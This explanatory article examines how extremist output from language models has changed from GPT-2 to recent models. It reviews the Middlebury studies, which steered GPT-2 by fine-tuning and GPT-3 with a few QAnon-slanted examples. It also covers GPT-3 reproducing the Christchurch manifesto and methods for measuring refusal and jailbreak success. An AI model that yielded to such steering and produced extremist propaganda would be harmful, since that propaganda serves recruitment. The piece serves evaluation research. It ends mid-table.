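# How extremist content from language models changes as the models improve

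## What is extremist content, and what changes between model generations?

Large language models are programs that produce text in response to text. Developers train them on very large collections of writing, so they can imitate most genres in those collections, including extremist writing. Extremist content is text that promotes as necessary or right either hostile action against an out-group (people whom a group treats as outsiders) or the violent or authoritarian overthrow of others' rights.

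Developers often replace their models, and each replacement is a new model generation, as OpenAI's GPT-3 was after GPT-2. A new generation usually writes better than the last. It may also decline more requests, because developers train their models to turn down harmful ones. Whether extremist output gets worse as models improve therefore depends on both what a model can write and which requests it declines. It also depends on what counts as extremist, which governments and researchers define differently.

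### Three definitions and one leaflet

Suppose the old families of a hypothetical town write a leaflet. In it, they argue that the town can survive only if the families who moved in from the next valley never again vote in local elections or hold a stall in the market. The leaflet contains no threats and does not mention violence.

In *Extremism*, Berger (2018) defines extremism as the belief that a group's survival or success "can never be separated from the need for hostile action" against outsiders. The leaflet fits this definition fairly clearly, because it has an in-group, an out-group and a hostile act, which for Berger can be discrimination as well as violence. The word "never" excludes conditional demands. If the old families had asked to keep newcomers out of the market only until a shortage of stalls ended, their demand would have been unfair but not extremist. The definition also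 excludes mere disapproval. In Berger's example, objecting to a religion's tenets is not extremist, but demanding the arrest or deportation of all its adherents is.

The UK government's *New definition of extremism (2024)*, published on 14 March 2024, defines extremism as the promotion of any violent, hateful or intolerant ideology that aims to destroy other people's fundamental rights, to overturn or replace the country's liberal parliamentary democracy, or deliberately to make it easier for others to do either. The leaflet seems to fit, because its proposal would take away the vote, which the guidance lists among democratic rights, and "intolerance" in the guidance means active repression and not just strong dislike. However, the government exempts lawful campaigning for a change in the law, and it tells officials to examine intention and patterns of behaviour, typically three or more instances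 within six months. One leaflet therefore probably falls outside the definition if the old families are petitioning Parliament. The leaflet would have more easily met the previous, looser definition, which the law firm Withers quotes in *Protecting charities from abuse for extremist purposes* (2024) as "vocal or active opposition to our fundamental values", democracy included.

Schmid (2013), in *Radicalisation, De-Radicalisation, Counter-Radicalisation*, lists traits of extremist groups instead of giving a single test. These groups tend to be anti-democratic, anti-pluralist, intolerant and uncompromising. They believe that the end justifies the means, and they prefer force to persuasion and orders to dialogue. Schmid distinguishes them from radicals, who may want sweeping change but accept diversity and argue for their case. The leaflet is intolerant and hostile to pluralism, but it does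 not mention force. A group need only show many of the traits, so whether something counts as extremist is a matter of degree. Schmid (2014), in *Violent and Non-Violent Extremism*, later rejected the distinction between violent and non-violent extremism, which strengthens the case for counting the leaflet as extremist.

All three definitions are about people and movements. Text from a language model has no author whose intentions or six-month record an official could examine, so researchers scoring it must judge the words alone. This removes much of the context that the UK government calls essential, and it favours a test like Berger's, which a reader can apply to a single page.

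Extremist content also overlaps with three related kinds of text. Hate speech expresses hatred of an out-group but need not present hostile action as necessary; a leaflet that only insulted the newcomers would be hate speech. Disinformation is false or misleading material spread to deceive, such as a forged notice that the newcomers had rigged a council vote, and it may have no ideological content. Extremist content need not include any false statements of fact. Attack instructions explain how to do harm, whereas extremist content argues that harm is justified. *AI Extremism* (Baele and Brace, 2024), which adopts Berger's definition, also treats creating content and getting access to know-how as separate uses of generative models. The distinction matters when judging risk because instructions either work or fail, while propaganda can only have an effect through the people who read it.

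### Where models pick up extremist idiom

Developers first pre-train a language model by running an enormous body of text through it while it repeatedly predicts what comes next. When a prediction is wrong, the training procedure slightly adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that set the strength of the connections inside it. The model learns genres this way, without anyone writing rules for them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl et al., 2026) gives the example of a model that has processed enough nineteenth-century English verse to recognise new Romantic poems and produce more of them. A model can learn to do the same with manifestos and hostile forum posts if its training text includes enough of them.

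Researchers have struggled to establish how much extremist content is in training data, because developers disclose little about that data. One exception is Dolma, an open collection of about 3 trillion tokens (words or parts of words) of English, compiled to train the OLMo models. *Beyond the pale* (Nikolaev and Mattheis, 2026) searched a random sample of 200,000 Dolma documents for extremist speech.

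Nikolaev and Mattheis used four language models as classifiers: Llama 3.3, Qwen 2.5, Qwen 3.5 and Gemma 4. Each model received a definition of extremism and a document, and answered yes or no. The definitions were the three above, lightly adapted (the study misdates the UK one to 2014), and the prompt told the models to ignore who had written the document. As a check, they also ran a combined prompt that asked whether a document met any of the three definitions. A model that does the task correctly should flag more documents under the combined prompt than under any one definition. Llama failed this check, flagging 1,356 documents under Berger's definition alone but only 1,262 under the combined prompt.

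OpenAI's GPT-4o mini then rechecked everything the classifiers had flagged. It upheld 217 of the 390 documents that Gemma had flagged with the combined prompt, but only 280 of Llama's 1,262. Finally, Mattheis, a specialist in extremist speech, closely read 30 of the documents that Gemma had flagged and GPT-4o mini had upheld, ten for each definition.

Ten of the 30 were extremist. Nine of those carried right-wing narratives, two of them with explicit calls for violence, and one was left-wing. Another six were hate speech without an extremist narrative. The remaining 14 were a mixed group:

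- four news articles about extremism or terrorism
- four highly partisan or violent texts that stopped short of extremism
- four political discussions from outside Europe and the English-speaking world, which Mattheis could not judge without local context
- one text that tried to make extreme ideas look normal
- one harmless text

The choice of definition seems to have affected the results. Five of the ten documents under the UK definition were extremist, compared with three under Schmid's and two under Berger's. Another four under Berger's were hate speech instead. Ten documents per definition are too few to rank the definitions, although the pattern fits Berger's broad wording.

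Nikolaev and Mattheis estimate from these results that about 100 of the 200,000 documents, or 1 in 2,000, contain extremist narratives or hate speech. The rate is nearer 1 in 3,000 if we count only the extremist third of the expert's sample. Dolma holds roughly 5 billion documents besides computer code, so a rate of 1 in 2,000 would mean about 2.5 million such documents. Nikolaev and Mattheis allow for a tenfold overcount and put the number in the hundreds of thousands.

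They call their figure a lower bound because nobody rechecked the documents that the classifiers rejected, and any extremist text among those would raise the count. But the figure could still be too high, because the estimate that about 100 of some 200 flagged documents were genuine relies on a single expert's reading of 30. The expert judged 16 of those 30 to be genuine, which is compatible with a true share anywhere between about 36 and 70 per cent, or roughly 70 to 140 documents before adding any the classifiers missed. The order of magnitude looks sound, but the exact rate is too uncertain to be given much weight.

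None of the 30 texts was jihadist, and only one news story concerned jihadist terrorism. Nikolaev and Mattheis suggest that internet platforms may remove jihadist material more thoroughly because official lists of banned terrorist organisations concentrate on jihadist groups. This is plausible, but the sample is too small to confirm it. If one in ten of the extremist documents in Dolma were jihadist, a random draw of ten would contain none about a third of the time.

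Dolma is also not the training data of the best-known commercial models. But most of it comes from widely used web collections, and Nikolaev and Mattheis think it highly probable that most general-purpose models have processed the same documents. Their study measured what is in the data but did not test what a model trained on it writes.

### What a model can write and what it will write

Pre-training produces a base model, which continues whatever text it receives. Developers then fine-tune the model by training it further on a chosen set of texts. They also use human feedback, training the model to give the kinds of answers that people rate highly. Safety training uses the same methods to teach the model to decline harmful requests. Many products add a separate filter that blocks harmful prompts or answers, so a refusal does not always come from the model.

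Prompting, by contrast, leaves the model's weights unchanged. In zero-shot prompting, the user types only a request. In few-shot prompting, the user also includes a few examples of the kind of text they want, which the model imitates.

How far an outsider can change a model depends on how its developer releases it. People use a closed model only through a service run by its developer or a partner, who can monitor requests and correct faults for everyone at once. An open-weight model is a file that anyone with enough computing power can download, run and alter. The developer cannot recall it. Bengio and colleagues note that users can undo its safety training much more easily than a closed model's.

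That last fact shows why it helps to separate capability from disposition. Capability is what a model could write if it did not refuse, and disposition is what it tends to write, depending on who asks and the reason they give. Suppose someone asks two models for the leaflet about the newcomers. An early model with no safety training complies, but loses track of its argument by the second paragraph. A recent model declines. If the user then says the leaflet is for a school lesson on prejudice, the recent model writes a fluent one with a warning at the top, a response known as hedged compliance. The early model has little capability and a permissive disposition, while the recent one is far more capable and its disposition shifts with the purpose the user gives.

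Neither property is easy to judge from a single response. A refusal doesn't show how good the text would have been. Clumsy text may come from a weak model, a badly worded request, or training that steers the model away from the subject.

Roughly, pre-training supplies capability and safety training shapes disposition, but the division is not clean. Bengio and colleagues report that since January 2025 gains in capability have come increasingly from later training and from extra computation when the model is used. Developers can also limit capability directly by filtering harmful documents out of the training data.

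### From GPT-2 to the models of December 2026

OpenAI's GPT series gives the longest continuous record of these changes. *From GPT-3 to GPT-5* (Afridi, Ullah and colleagues, 2026) traces the series using technical papers, product documentation and outside studies.

| Year | Model | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | GPT-2 | Continues a given text; OpenAI released the weights |
| 2020 | GPT-3 | Size (175 billion weights and other learned numbers); learning a task from a few examples in the prompt; room for 2,048 tokens at a time |
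| 2022 | GPT-3.5 | Following plain instructions, after training on human feedback; conversation; routine refusals |
| 2023 | GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo | Stronger reasoning; images as input; room for 128,000 tokens in the Turbo version |
| 2024 | GPT-4o | Speech and images in close to real time |
| 2025 | GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 | Room for about a million tokens in GPT-4.1; in GPT-5, automatic switching between a fast model and a slower reasoning model |
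| 2026 | GPT-5.4, later GPT-6.2 Astra | In GPT-5.4, adjustable reasoning effort, answers of up to 128,000 tokens, and use of web search and other tools |

Two of these steps matter most for extremist content. With GPT-3, users no longer had to retrain a model to get a particular style, because a few examples in the prompt could be enough. Researchers who tested GPT-2 and GPT-3 for extremist output were studying these early models. With GPT-3.5, the examples became optional too, a change that Afridi and colleagues describe as a move from showing the model a pattern to telling an assistant what one wants. This opened the models to people with no skill in writing prompts. At the same time, it gave developers a natural way to add refusals, because a model that follows instructions can learn which ones to decline.

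Newer models can also handle more text at once, which means they have a larger context window. GPT-3's window was 2,048 tokens, or a few pages, shared between the prompt and the answer. A model with a window of a million tokens can take in several books and keep a long conversation in view, so its disposition may depend on everything earlier in the exchange as well as on the latest request. GPT-5 made it even less clear what "the model" refers to, because the system routes requests among its component models.

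OpenAI no longer leads on every measure. The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis ranked Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 first on 17 November and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra second, ahead of Google's Gemini 4 Carbon (*OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*, 2026). The same two models top the capabilities index of the research group Epoch AI. Yet *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that neither met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee when tried on the group's own work tasks. General rankings are an uncertain guide even to ordinary office work, and a worse guide to how well or how readily a model would write propaganda.

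## What did the first comparison, of GPT-2 and GPT-3, find?

Researchers at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies' Center on Terrorism, Extremism, and Counterterrorism were the first to compare how well two generations of language models generate extremist content. They studied GPT-2 in 2019 and GPT-3 in 2020, and concluded in the second study that GPT-3 was a "significant improvement" on GPT-2 at generating extremist texts. GPT-3 took far less work to steer, but it is harder to say whether it produced better propaganda, because the researchers tested the two models in different ways and asked no readers to judge the results.

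### Four copies of GPT-2

OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019, in four sizes from 124 million to about 1.5 billion parameters (weights and other learned numbers). It published only the smallest at first, because it feared that people would use the larger ones to write fake news, impersonate others by email or automate abuse on social media. It released the others in stages over the next nine months. Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019), in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, describe how OpenAI meanwhile gave four outside research groups access to the model to study its possible harms. One was Middlebury's center, whose study, by Alex Newhouse, Jason Blazakis and Kris McGuffie, is an appendix to OpenAI's report.

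Given a short opening phrase, GPT-2 may produce text on almost any subject, so Newhouse and colleagues used fine-tuning to direct its output. They assembled four collections of extremist writing (white supremacist, jihadist, anarchist and Marxist-Leninist) and trained a separate copy of GPT-2 on each.

They then gave all four copies the same neutral opening, the first half of a sentence about the greatest danger facing the world, and collected about 50 outputs from each. To get longer texts, they had each copy write a passage and then extend it three times. Since every copy started from the same words, any differences between their outputs must have come from the fine-tuning or from chance.

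Newhouse and colleagues wanted to know whether each copy's outputs were consistent with one another and with the texts it was trained on. They measured vocabulary because they thought any direct score for ideology would be imprecise.

The first measure, term frequency–inverse document frequency, picks out words that are common in one set of texts and rare in the others. It multiplies the number of times a word appears in a set by a factor that shrinks as more sets contain the word. In a common version of the formula, the factor is log(*N*/*n*), where *N* is the number of sets and *n* is the number that contain the word. With four sets, "people" would score zero if it appeared in all of them, because log(4/4) is zero. A word that appeared 30 times in the Marxist-Leninist set and nowhere else would score 30 × log 4, or about 42.

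Newhouse and colleagues listed the ten highest-scoring terms for each copy. The list for the original GPT-2 ranged over many subjects, while the lists for the fine-tuned copies were full of words from the relevant ideology. The researchers took this as a sign that GPT-2 picks up the nuances of an ideology fairly quickly.

The second measure was topic clustering, which groups texts by the words that tend to occur together, without any information about where each text came from. Newhouse and colleagues first used latent semantic analysis, forcing the outputs into four topics, and got clear clusters along ideological lines. They also used latent Dirichlet allocation, which lists the words most typical of each topic, but this clearly separated only two of the four ideologies. One list consisted largely of Marxist vocabulary, such as "proletariat" and "bourgeoisie", and another of jihadist vocabulary.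 A third was mostly everyday verbs such as "say", "make" and "go", and the fourth put "european" and "nation" together with "anarchist". Newhouse and colleagues conceded that the right-wing topic was not immediately apparent, but the anarchist one is hard to find too.

A more basic problem was that the outputs could contradict themselves. In one passage, the white supremacist copy attacked imperialism and urged the left to destroy Christianity, then returned a few lines later to denouncing Islam. Newhouse and colleagues traced the lapse to the manifesto of Anders Breivik, who murdered 77 people in Norway in 2011. Breivik had set out common arguments against Christianity in order to rebut them, and GPT-2 had learned the language of both sides without keeping to his. Similarly, an example from the jihadist copy calls on readers to support the caliphate but ends by declaring that there is no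 good in a list of men, one of whom shares a name with the Islamic State's leader.

Neither vocabulary measure could have detected these lapses, because a text that condemns a movement shares most of its words with a text that praises it. This seriously limits a study of extremist content, which by definition takes a side. Newhouse and colleagues described such inconsistencies as few but did not count them. Their conclusion that fine-tuned GPT-2 can "produce substantively consistent text" is reasonable if it means each copy mostly kept to its subject and idiom, but their measures do not show that the copies could sustain an argument.

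Apart from a small test of an automatic detector, the rest of the study was only planned. Linguists at Middlebury would read the outputs closely, and extremism experts and ordinary readers would take a survey in which they tried to tell real extremist texts from fake ones. Elsewhere in the report, Solaiman and colleagues write that the center had already confirmed that fine-tuning makes GPT-2's text seem more human, but the appendix contains no human ratings to support this.

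OpenAI cited the study in *GPT-2 1.5B release*, its November 2019 announcement of the largest version of GPT-2, as evidence that people could fine-tune the model for misuse. OpenAI released that version anyway, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse so far.

### GPT-3 and a few examples

When GPT-3 followed in 2020, OpenAI did not release the weights but let approved users send prompts through an online interface. McGuffie and Newhouse (2020), in *The Radicalization Risks of GPT-3 and Advanced Neural Language Models*, tested the model through OpenAI's access programme for academics. They prompted it with questions or samples of extremist writing and read its output, without retraining it.

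McGuffie and Newhouse first tested GPT-3's knowledge with zero-shot questions about the Wagner Group (a Russian mercenary force), QAnon (an American conspiracy theory about a satanic elite) and the Atomwaffen Division (a neo-Nazi group that favours terrorism). They judged the answers about Wagner generally correct and those about Atomwaffen highly accurate. They did not publish a count of right and wrong answers, and at least one answer wrongly described Wagner's commander, Dmitry Utkin, as a member of the Russian parliament.

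GPT-3's answers about QAnon were neutral. When McGuffie and Newhouse asked whether "Q", the anonymous figure behind the theory, was really a military intelligence official, its answer was that there was no evidence for this and that Q had posted antisemitic comments.

McGuffie and Newhouse then gave GPT-3 three question-and-answer pairs written from a QAnon believer's point of view and asked about QAnon again. GPT-3's answers to the same questions were now conspiratorial, including that Q was a high-level government insider and that QAnon was not antisemitic. Its answers kept the believer's point of view when they asked more specific questions about the theory. The whole exercise took a few seconds.

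This is the best-controlled test in either study, because the model and the questions stayed the same and only the examples changed. It shows how easily a user could change GPT-3's stance. McGuffie and Newhouse describe the result as GPT-3's factual knowledge combined with the QAnon community's worldview, which slightly oversimplifies it, because some of the "facts" changed too. In the neutral answers, QAnon's claim was that John F. Kennedy Jr., the president's son, had faked his death and gone into hiding, but in the slanted answers the "deep state" had murdered him.

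The next test used threads from Iron March, a neo-Nazi forum that ran from 2011 to 2017 and from which Atomwaffen emerged. A thread is harder to imitate than a list of answers because it has several speakers and changes subject. GPT-3's context window was too small for a thread that had run for years, but the model could extend a snippet with replies from several points of view. It could also invent new threads, including one that recruited for Atomwaffen. McGuffie and Newhouse note that the results depended on the settings they used, and the quality varied. One invented post, for example, returns to its opening claim at the end without having argued for it.

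For the Russian-language test, McGuffie and Newhouse showed GPT-3 two real antisemitic posts in Russian and then described, in English, the further posts they wanted. GPT-3 wrote these in Russian, with more grammatical mistakes than in its English texts, but McGuffie and Newhouse found them understandable and ideologically consistent. At least one of the posts was not extremist. It said only that Crimea belongs to the Russian people, which is a nationalist claim but does not present hostile action against an out-group as necessary.

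Finally, they returned to manifestos, the genre that the center had used with GPT-2, and gave GPT-3 the first paragraph of one by the gunman who attacked a supermarket in El Paso, Texas, in 2019. GPT-3 produced a series of manifestos in different styles, including those of the Christchurch mosque attacker, a "sovereign citizen" (someone who denies that the law applies to them) and an anarcho-primitivist (someone who wants to abolish modern technology and the state).

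McGuffie and Newhouse report that GPT-2 had required more effort than GPT-3. To imitate the manifestos of white supremacist mass shooters, the center had trained GPT-2 on many complete manifestos. This took 10 to 12 hours on a modest rented computer, chosen to match the means of a group without state backing. The resulting model wrote everything in the tone of a manifesto and was hard to convert from white supremacist to jihadist output. With GPT-3, a user could switch ideology or format by changing a few lines of the prompt.

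### Four features of radicalising content

McGuffie and Newhouse also wanted to know whether GPT-3's output could help to radicalise people, by which they meant drawing them step by step into a commitment to violent extremism. From earlier research on radicalisation, they derived four features to look for. Radicalising content, in their account:

- builds a strong group identity, with several viewpoints inside a narrow ideological range
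- imitates real engagement within what looks like a large movement, even if the movement is small
- enables anonymity, and so encourages people to take part more often
- passes on knowledge and narratives, regularly and consistently, that influence what people think, feel and do

The Iron March test fits the first two features well. A thread in which six users agree about the enemy but differ about tactics makes a movement look lively to a newcomer, and one person with GPT-3 could write all six users' posts. This concern was new, because the work on GPT-2 had dealt with single texts in a single voice.

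The other two features are harder to find in a text. Anonymity is mainly a property of the forum where someone posts a text, and McGuffie and Newhouse argue that readers of anonymous boards may struggle to tell which posts are synthetic. The fourth feature is an effect on readers, which no one can observe from the output alone. McGuffie and Newhouse did not score their samples on any of the four features. They concluded from their own reading that GPT-3 could imitate the atmosphere of extremist communities and that this created a risk of recruitment. They also acknowledged that the role of the internet in radicalisation "continues to resist precise characterization" and that most research on it consists of case studies. Their four features are best read as a reasoned account of how synthetic text might do harm, which they did not test.

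### Was GPT-3 a "significant improvement"?

The claim that GPT-3 was significantly better than GPT-2 at extremist writing is based on comparing the two studies, which had little in common.

| | 2019 study | 2020 study |
|---|---|---|
| Model | GPT-2 | GPT-3 |
| Method of steering | Fine-tuning | Questions or examples in the prompt |
| Ideologies | White supremacist, jihadist, anarchist, Marxist-Leninist | Mostly far-right and QAnon, with one sovereign-citizen and one anarcho-primitivist text |
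| Prompts | One neutral opening phrase | Questions, forum threads, Russian posts, part of a manifesto |
| Outputs | About 50 from each of four copies | Seven sets of printed samples |
| Assessment | Word frequencies, topic clusters and the researchers' own reading | The researchers' own reading |

The center fine-tuned only GPT-2 and used few-shot prompting only on GPT-3, so its comparison can't separate the effect of the model from the effect of the method. Suppose the old families in the hypothetical town want a leaflet against the newcomers. One year they fine-tune GPT-2 on fifty of their old leaflets, and the next year they show GPT-3 three of the best. If the second leaflet is better, the reason could be the newer model or the choice of examples. To find out which, they would have to try both methods on both models, and the center tested only two of those four combinations.

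In the center's defence, GPT-2 would probably have done badly with a few examples. *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021) notes that GPT-2 was more than 100 times smaller than GPT-3 and mostly lacked the ability to learn a task from a few examples. OpenAI's paper on GPT-3, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), found that on 42 standard tests, few-shot performance rose faster with model size than zero-shot performance did. GPT-3 thus partly made the new method possible, and being easier to steer is a real improvement. But the phrase "significant improvement" does not distinguish being easier to steer from writing better extremist text.

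McGuffie and Newhouse also tested GPT-3 on a narrower range of ideologies. They left out jihadist and Marxist-Leninist writing, so their study provides no evidence of improvement on those two. Both studies covered the far right, but McGuffie and Newhouse did not reuse the 2019 opening phrase or vocabulary measures. Although the vocabulary measures were weak, repeating them would have given comparable numbers for both models.

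Other researchers were already making more controlled comparisons. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University and Miles McCain gave three sizes of GPT-2 the same first sentence of a news article and had about 200 people per model rate the resulting stories, as described in another appendix to the 2019 OpenAI report. *RealToxicityPrompts* (Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues, 2020), published the same month as McGuffie and Newhouse's study, compared GPT-2 and GPT-3 on identical prompts.

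Gehman and colleagues found that GPT-3 produced about as much toxic text as the smallest GPT-2, despite being about 1,400 times larger, while toxic prompts made both models' output considerably more toxic. They took about 100,000 sentences from web pages, cut each in half, and had several models, including these two, complete each first half 25 times. An automatic classifier scored each completion for toxicity, which is roughly the probability that a reader would find it rude or disrespectful. They kept the highest of the 25 scores for each prompt. These scores averaged 0.75 for both models when the prompt was toxic. When it was harmless, they averaged 0.51 for GPT-2 and 0.52 for GPT-3.

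This result suggests that GPT-3 was no more prone to abusive language than GPT-2. It does not refute McGuffie and Newhouse, because toxicity is not the same as extremism. A politely worded leaflet demanding that the newcomers lose the vote might get a low toxicity score. The completions were also no longer than 20 tokens, which is too short for an argument. If GPT-3 wrote better propaganda, it did so by keeping up a style or a line of thought over a longer text, which only McGuffie and Newhouse had examined, and only informally.

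### Who judged the output, and how much of it

In both studies, the people who produced the texts also judged them, knowing which model had written each one and what they had asked for. Neither study used blind raters, who don't know a text's source and so can't be swayed by the expectation that a newer model will be better. The second study also gave no scores, so other researchers can't check how large the improvement was.

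To avoid picking out unusually good results, McGuffie and Newhouse printed only examples from the first or second attempt at a prompt. This rules out running a prompt a hundred times and publishing the best result, but it still leaves some room for choice. If half of a model's attempts are convincing, a researcher who can pick the better of two will have a convincing one three times out of four. McGuffie and Newhouse also chose which prompts to include, and they did not report how many others they had tried. Their samples show that GPT-3 could produce such texts without much trial and error, but not how often it would.

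CREST, a British centre for research on security threats, later took a less alarming view of unmodified models. Its *Artificial Intelligence and Extremism* praises the Middlebury report as a "much-needed first exploration" but argues that nobody could use an off-the-shelf model to mass-produce truly convincing extremist prose. A model would need fine-tuning to get each movement's own slang, references and habits of phrase right, and insiders soon notice mistakes. McGuffie and Newhouse, by contrast, had written that short prompts were enough to produce text that "would believably appear in far-right extremist communities online".

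The evidence does not settle this disagreement. CREST's researchers found that even fine-tuned models generated a lot of unusable text, which is a reason to doubt that a few examples would be enough. But they did not report testing GPT-3 with the Middlebury prompts, and the slanted QAnon answers show that few-shot prompting could at least bring out a movement's vocabulary and beliefs. One side may also have had in mind a single forum post that passes unnoticed, and the other thousands of posts that need no correction, which are harder to produce.

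### Writing or remembering?

GPT-3 may have copied some of its most convincing output from its training data. Language models sometimes reproduce passages from that data word for word, and Nikolaev and Mattheis also warn that this can happen with extremist documents. If it happened in the manifesto test, the text would sound authentic because a real extremist had written it.

There is good evidence that this happened in the Christchurch example. ITV's *New Zealand suspect Brenton Tarrant ‘says he is racist eco-fascist’* (2019), a news report from the day of the attack, quotes the opening of the attacker's real manifesto. The passage that McGuffie and Newhouse print as a Christchurch-style manifesto contains the same sentences about the writer's age, parents and schooling, in the same order and with the same grammatical mistake. According to CREST, GPT-3's training text was gathered between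 2016 and 2019. The attack took place in March 2019, so the training text could easily have included the manifesto or news reports quoting it.

It is not certain whether GPT-3 or the researchers supplied the passage. McGuffie and Newhouse write that they prompted GPT-3 with the El Paso paragraph, which would make everything after it GPT-3's output. But their title for the sample uses the plural "manifestos", so the Christchurch text may also have been part of the prompt. The passage is not evidence that GPT-3 could compose a manifesto, whether GPT-3 reproduced it from its training data or the researchers typed it in.

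Without it, the manifesto test is much less impressive. The sovereign-citizen text is a single paragraph that rejects the authority of courts and governments. It would not meet Berger's definition of extremism, because it identifies no group as the enemy and calls for no hostile act. The anarcho-primitivist text does call for revolution, but in general terms that someone who knew nothing about the movement could have written.

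GPT-2 could also reproduce text from its training data. *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (2020) reports that more than 600 of 1,800 candidate samples generated from GPT-2 were exact copies of training text. The 18 procedures used to generate the samples were designed to find memorised passages, so the proportion does not apply to ordinary GPT-2 output. The result still shows that fluent text from a model of this period is weak evidence of skill unless someone has searched for its source.

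Fine-tuning makes such a search even more important, because it repeatedly exposes the model to a small number of texts. One of the white supremacist outputs from 2019 includes a self-description very close to a line in the Christchurch manifesto. The forum threads are harder to check. Gehman and colleagues found that GPT-2's training data included at least 63,000 documents that users had shared on Reddit forums which the site later banned or restricted, and GPT-3 was trained on an expanded version of the same collection. GPT-3's training data therefore probably included plenty of hostile online writing, but that does not show that the model copied any particular post.

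This objection applies least to the slanted QAnon answers. GPT-3 gave opposite answers to the same questions depending on the examples in its prompt, so it must at least have been selecting material that fit their stance.

### Less effort, more formats

The part of the claim about effort holds up well. Ten to twelve hours of training is roughly ten thousand times as long as the few seconds that McGuffie and Newhouse needed to make GPT-3 answer like a QAnon believer. The ratio exaggerates the practical saving a little, because fine-tuning is done once, while a few-shot user has to include the examples in every new prompt. But GPT-3 also removed the need to collect a large set of texts and to know how to train a model. CREST likewise considers the falling cost of producing such content the main danger of language models, more important than any ability to produce propaganda automatically.

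Much of the effort had moved from the user to the developer. CREST cites an estimate that GPT-3 cost more than $15 million to develop, on top of salaries. OpenAI also decided who could use GPT-3, whereas anyone could download and retrain GPT-2. Neither model had learned to refuse requests, so the two studies concern capability and provide almost no evidence about disposition. Restrictions on GPT-3 came from outside the model. VentureBeat's *Cutting-edge language models can produce convincing misinformation if we don't stop them*, which reported on the Middlebury study, describes OpenAI's experiments with filters for toxic language. McGuffie and Newhouse considered OpenAI's precautions strong and were more worried about unregulated copies of the model.

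The claim about formats also holds, with a qualification. One unmodified GPT-3 could answer questions, write forum threads, compose short posts in Russian and attempt manifestos. No single fine-tuned copy of GPT-2 could do all of that. However, the copy that answered every prompt in the style of a manifesto had been trained on manifestos. The center did not train a copy on forum threads, so its work does not show that GPT-2 could not write them.

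Neither study measured the effect on readers. *Truth, Lies, and Automation*, from CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, tested GPT-3 separately and found that it could easily mimic the style of QAnon messages, but said it was "unclear how potential followers would respond". McGuffie and Newhouse had much the same reservation, and ended their study by recommending a survey to find out whether people believe synthetic extremist text and whether it works on them. Their center had announced a survey of expert and lay readers a year earlier, in its study of GPT-2, but it was later researchers who asked experts whether they could tell synthetic text from genuine text.

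## How can two generations be compared fairly?

The Middlebury researchers changed the model, the method of steering it and most of the prompts at once. A fair comparison changes only the model, so that a difference in the results has one likely cause. This is hard because the same wording can affect two models differently, raters disagree about which answers are extremist, and recent products contain much more than a model.

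### Prompts and effort

Researchers can give both models the same prompts to see how each responds to a given request. Or they can look for the prompts that work best on each model, to find out what a determined person could get from it.

These approaches can give different results. *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations* (2026) used an automated search to find prompts that drew harmful content from each of four generations of Google's Gemma models. Prompts that worked on one generation worked on another only 1.4 to 7.9 per cent of the time. A researcher who reused an older model's successful prompts on its successor would therefore find little harmful content and might wrongly conclude that the successor was safe.

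The prompts must also ask for something harmful. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, examined 160 supposedly harmful prompts from an earlier study. Of the ten about political activities, they judged that answering one would clearly break OpenAI's rules, answering seven might, and answering two would not. A test of extremist content should include a request for the leaflet against the newcomers but not a request for a history of the town's quarrels, because a model that writes the history has done nothing wrong.

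Researchers also have to put equal effort into testing each model. A researcher who spends a week on the new model and an afternoon on the old one will probably get more harmful answers from the new one. The number of attempts at each prompt makes a particularly large difference. If a model has a chance *p* of giving a harmful answer on one attempt, the chance of at least one harmful answer in *K* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*K*. With *p* at 1 per cent, 392 attempts give a 98 per cent chance of at least one harmful answer.

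Chouldechova and colleagues took the number 392 from a real comparison of two methods for getting around refusals. The researchers who ran that comparison reported success rates of 89 per cent for their own method and 31 per cent for a rival, but they allowed their own method 392 answers per prompt and the rival only one. Chouldechova and colleagues also put the 160 prompts, unaltered, to Llama 2, an open-weight model from Meta, 50 times each. For 83 per cent of the prompts, at least one answer was judged harmful. The original study, which took one answer per prompt, had reported 31 per cent for the same model. The two studies used different judges, but the extra attempts probably explain most of the gap.

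Single-attempt and best-of-50 rates are both legitimate, but comparing one model's single-attempt rate with another's best-of-50 rate is a mistake, because the first reflects casual use and the second reflects a patient user who keeps trying. Repeating each prompt is useful for measuring either rate, since a model can refuse a request once and grant it the next time.

### Refusals, successes and severity

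The simplest measure is the refusal rate:

refusal rate = requests declined ÷ harmful requests made

The attack success rate counts harmful answers instead:

attack success rate = requests that drew harmful content ÷ harmful requests made

The two rates need not add up to 100 per cent, because a model can accept a request and still write nothing harmful. For example, a model asked for the leaflet might write one that welcomes the newcomers. The Gemma study found that counting every non-refusal as harmful overstated harmful output by a factor of two to three. ADL, an American organisation that campaigns against antisemitism, avoided this problem by scoring refusals, evasions and harmful content separately when it tested 17 open-weight models alongside GPT-4o and GPT-5.

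Neither rate separates a mildly hostile paragraph from a call to violence. A severity-weighted score does so by giving each answer a weight *w*, from 0 for a refusal or a harmless answer to 1 for the worst, and taking the average over all *N* requests:

severity-weighted score = (*w*₁ + *w*₂ + … + *w*ₙ) ÷ *N*, where *n* = *N*

*XGUARD* (Abishethvarman, Chandna and colleagues, 2025) grades extremist output on a scale from 0 to 4. On such a scale, the weight of an answer could be its level divided by four. Suppose that out of 100 requests, one model gives 20 answers at level 2 and another gives 10 at level 4. Their attack success rates are 20 and 10 per cent, but both have a severity-weighted score of 0.10. If the researcher decides that a level 4 answer is four times as bad as a level 2 answer, rather than twice as bad, the first model's score falls to 0.05. Since the weights are a matter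 of judgement, researchers should also publish the number of answers at each level.

A model that refused everything would score perfectly on all of these measures. Developers therefore also count refusals of harmless requests, as OpenAI did when it compared GPT-6 Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol. In a test of extremist content, the harmless requests might include one from a teacher who wants help explaining how propaganda works.

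### Usable output

None of these measures says how good the writing is. A simple calculation brings capability and disposition together:

usable output = requests made × share answered × share of answers good enough to use

The figures below are invented.

| | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
| Requests made | 200 | 200 |
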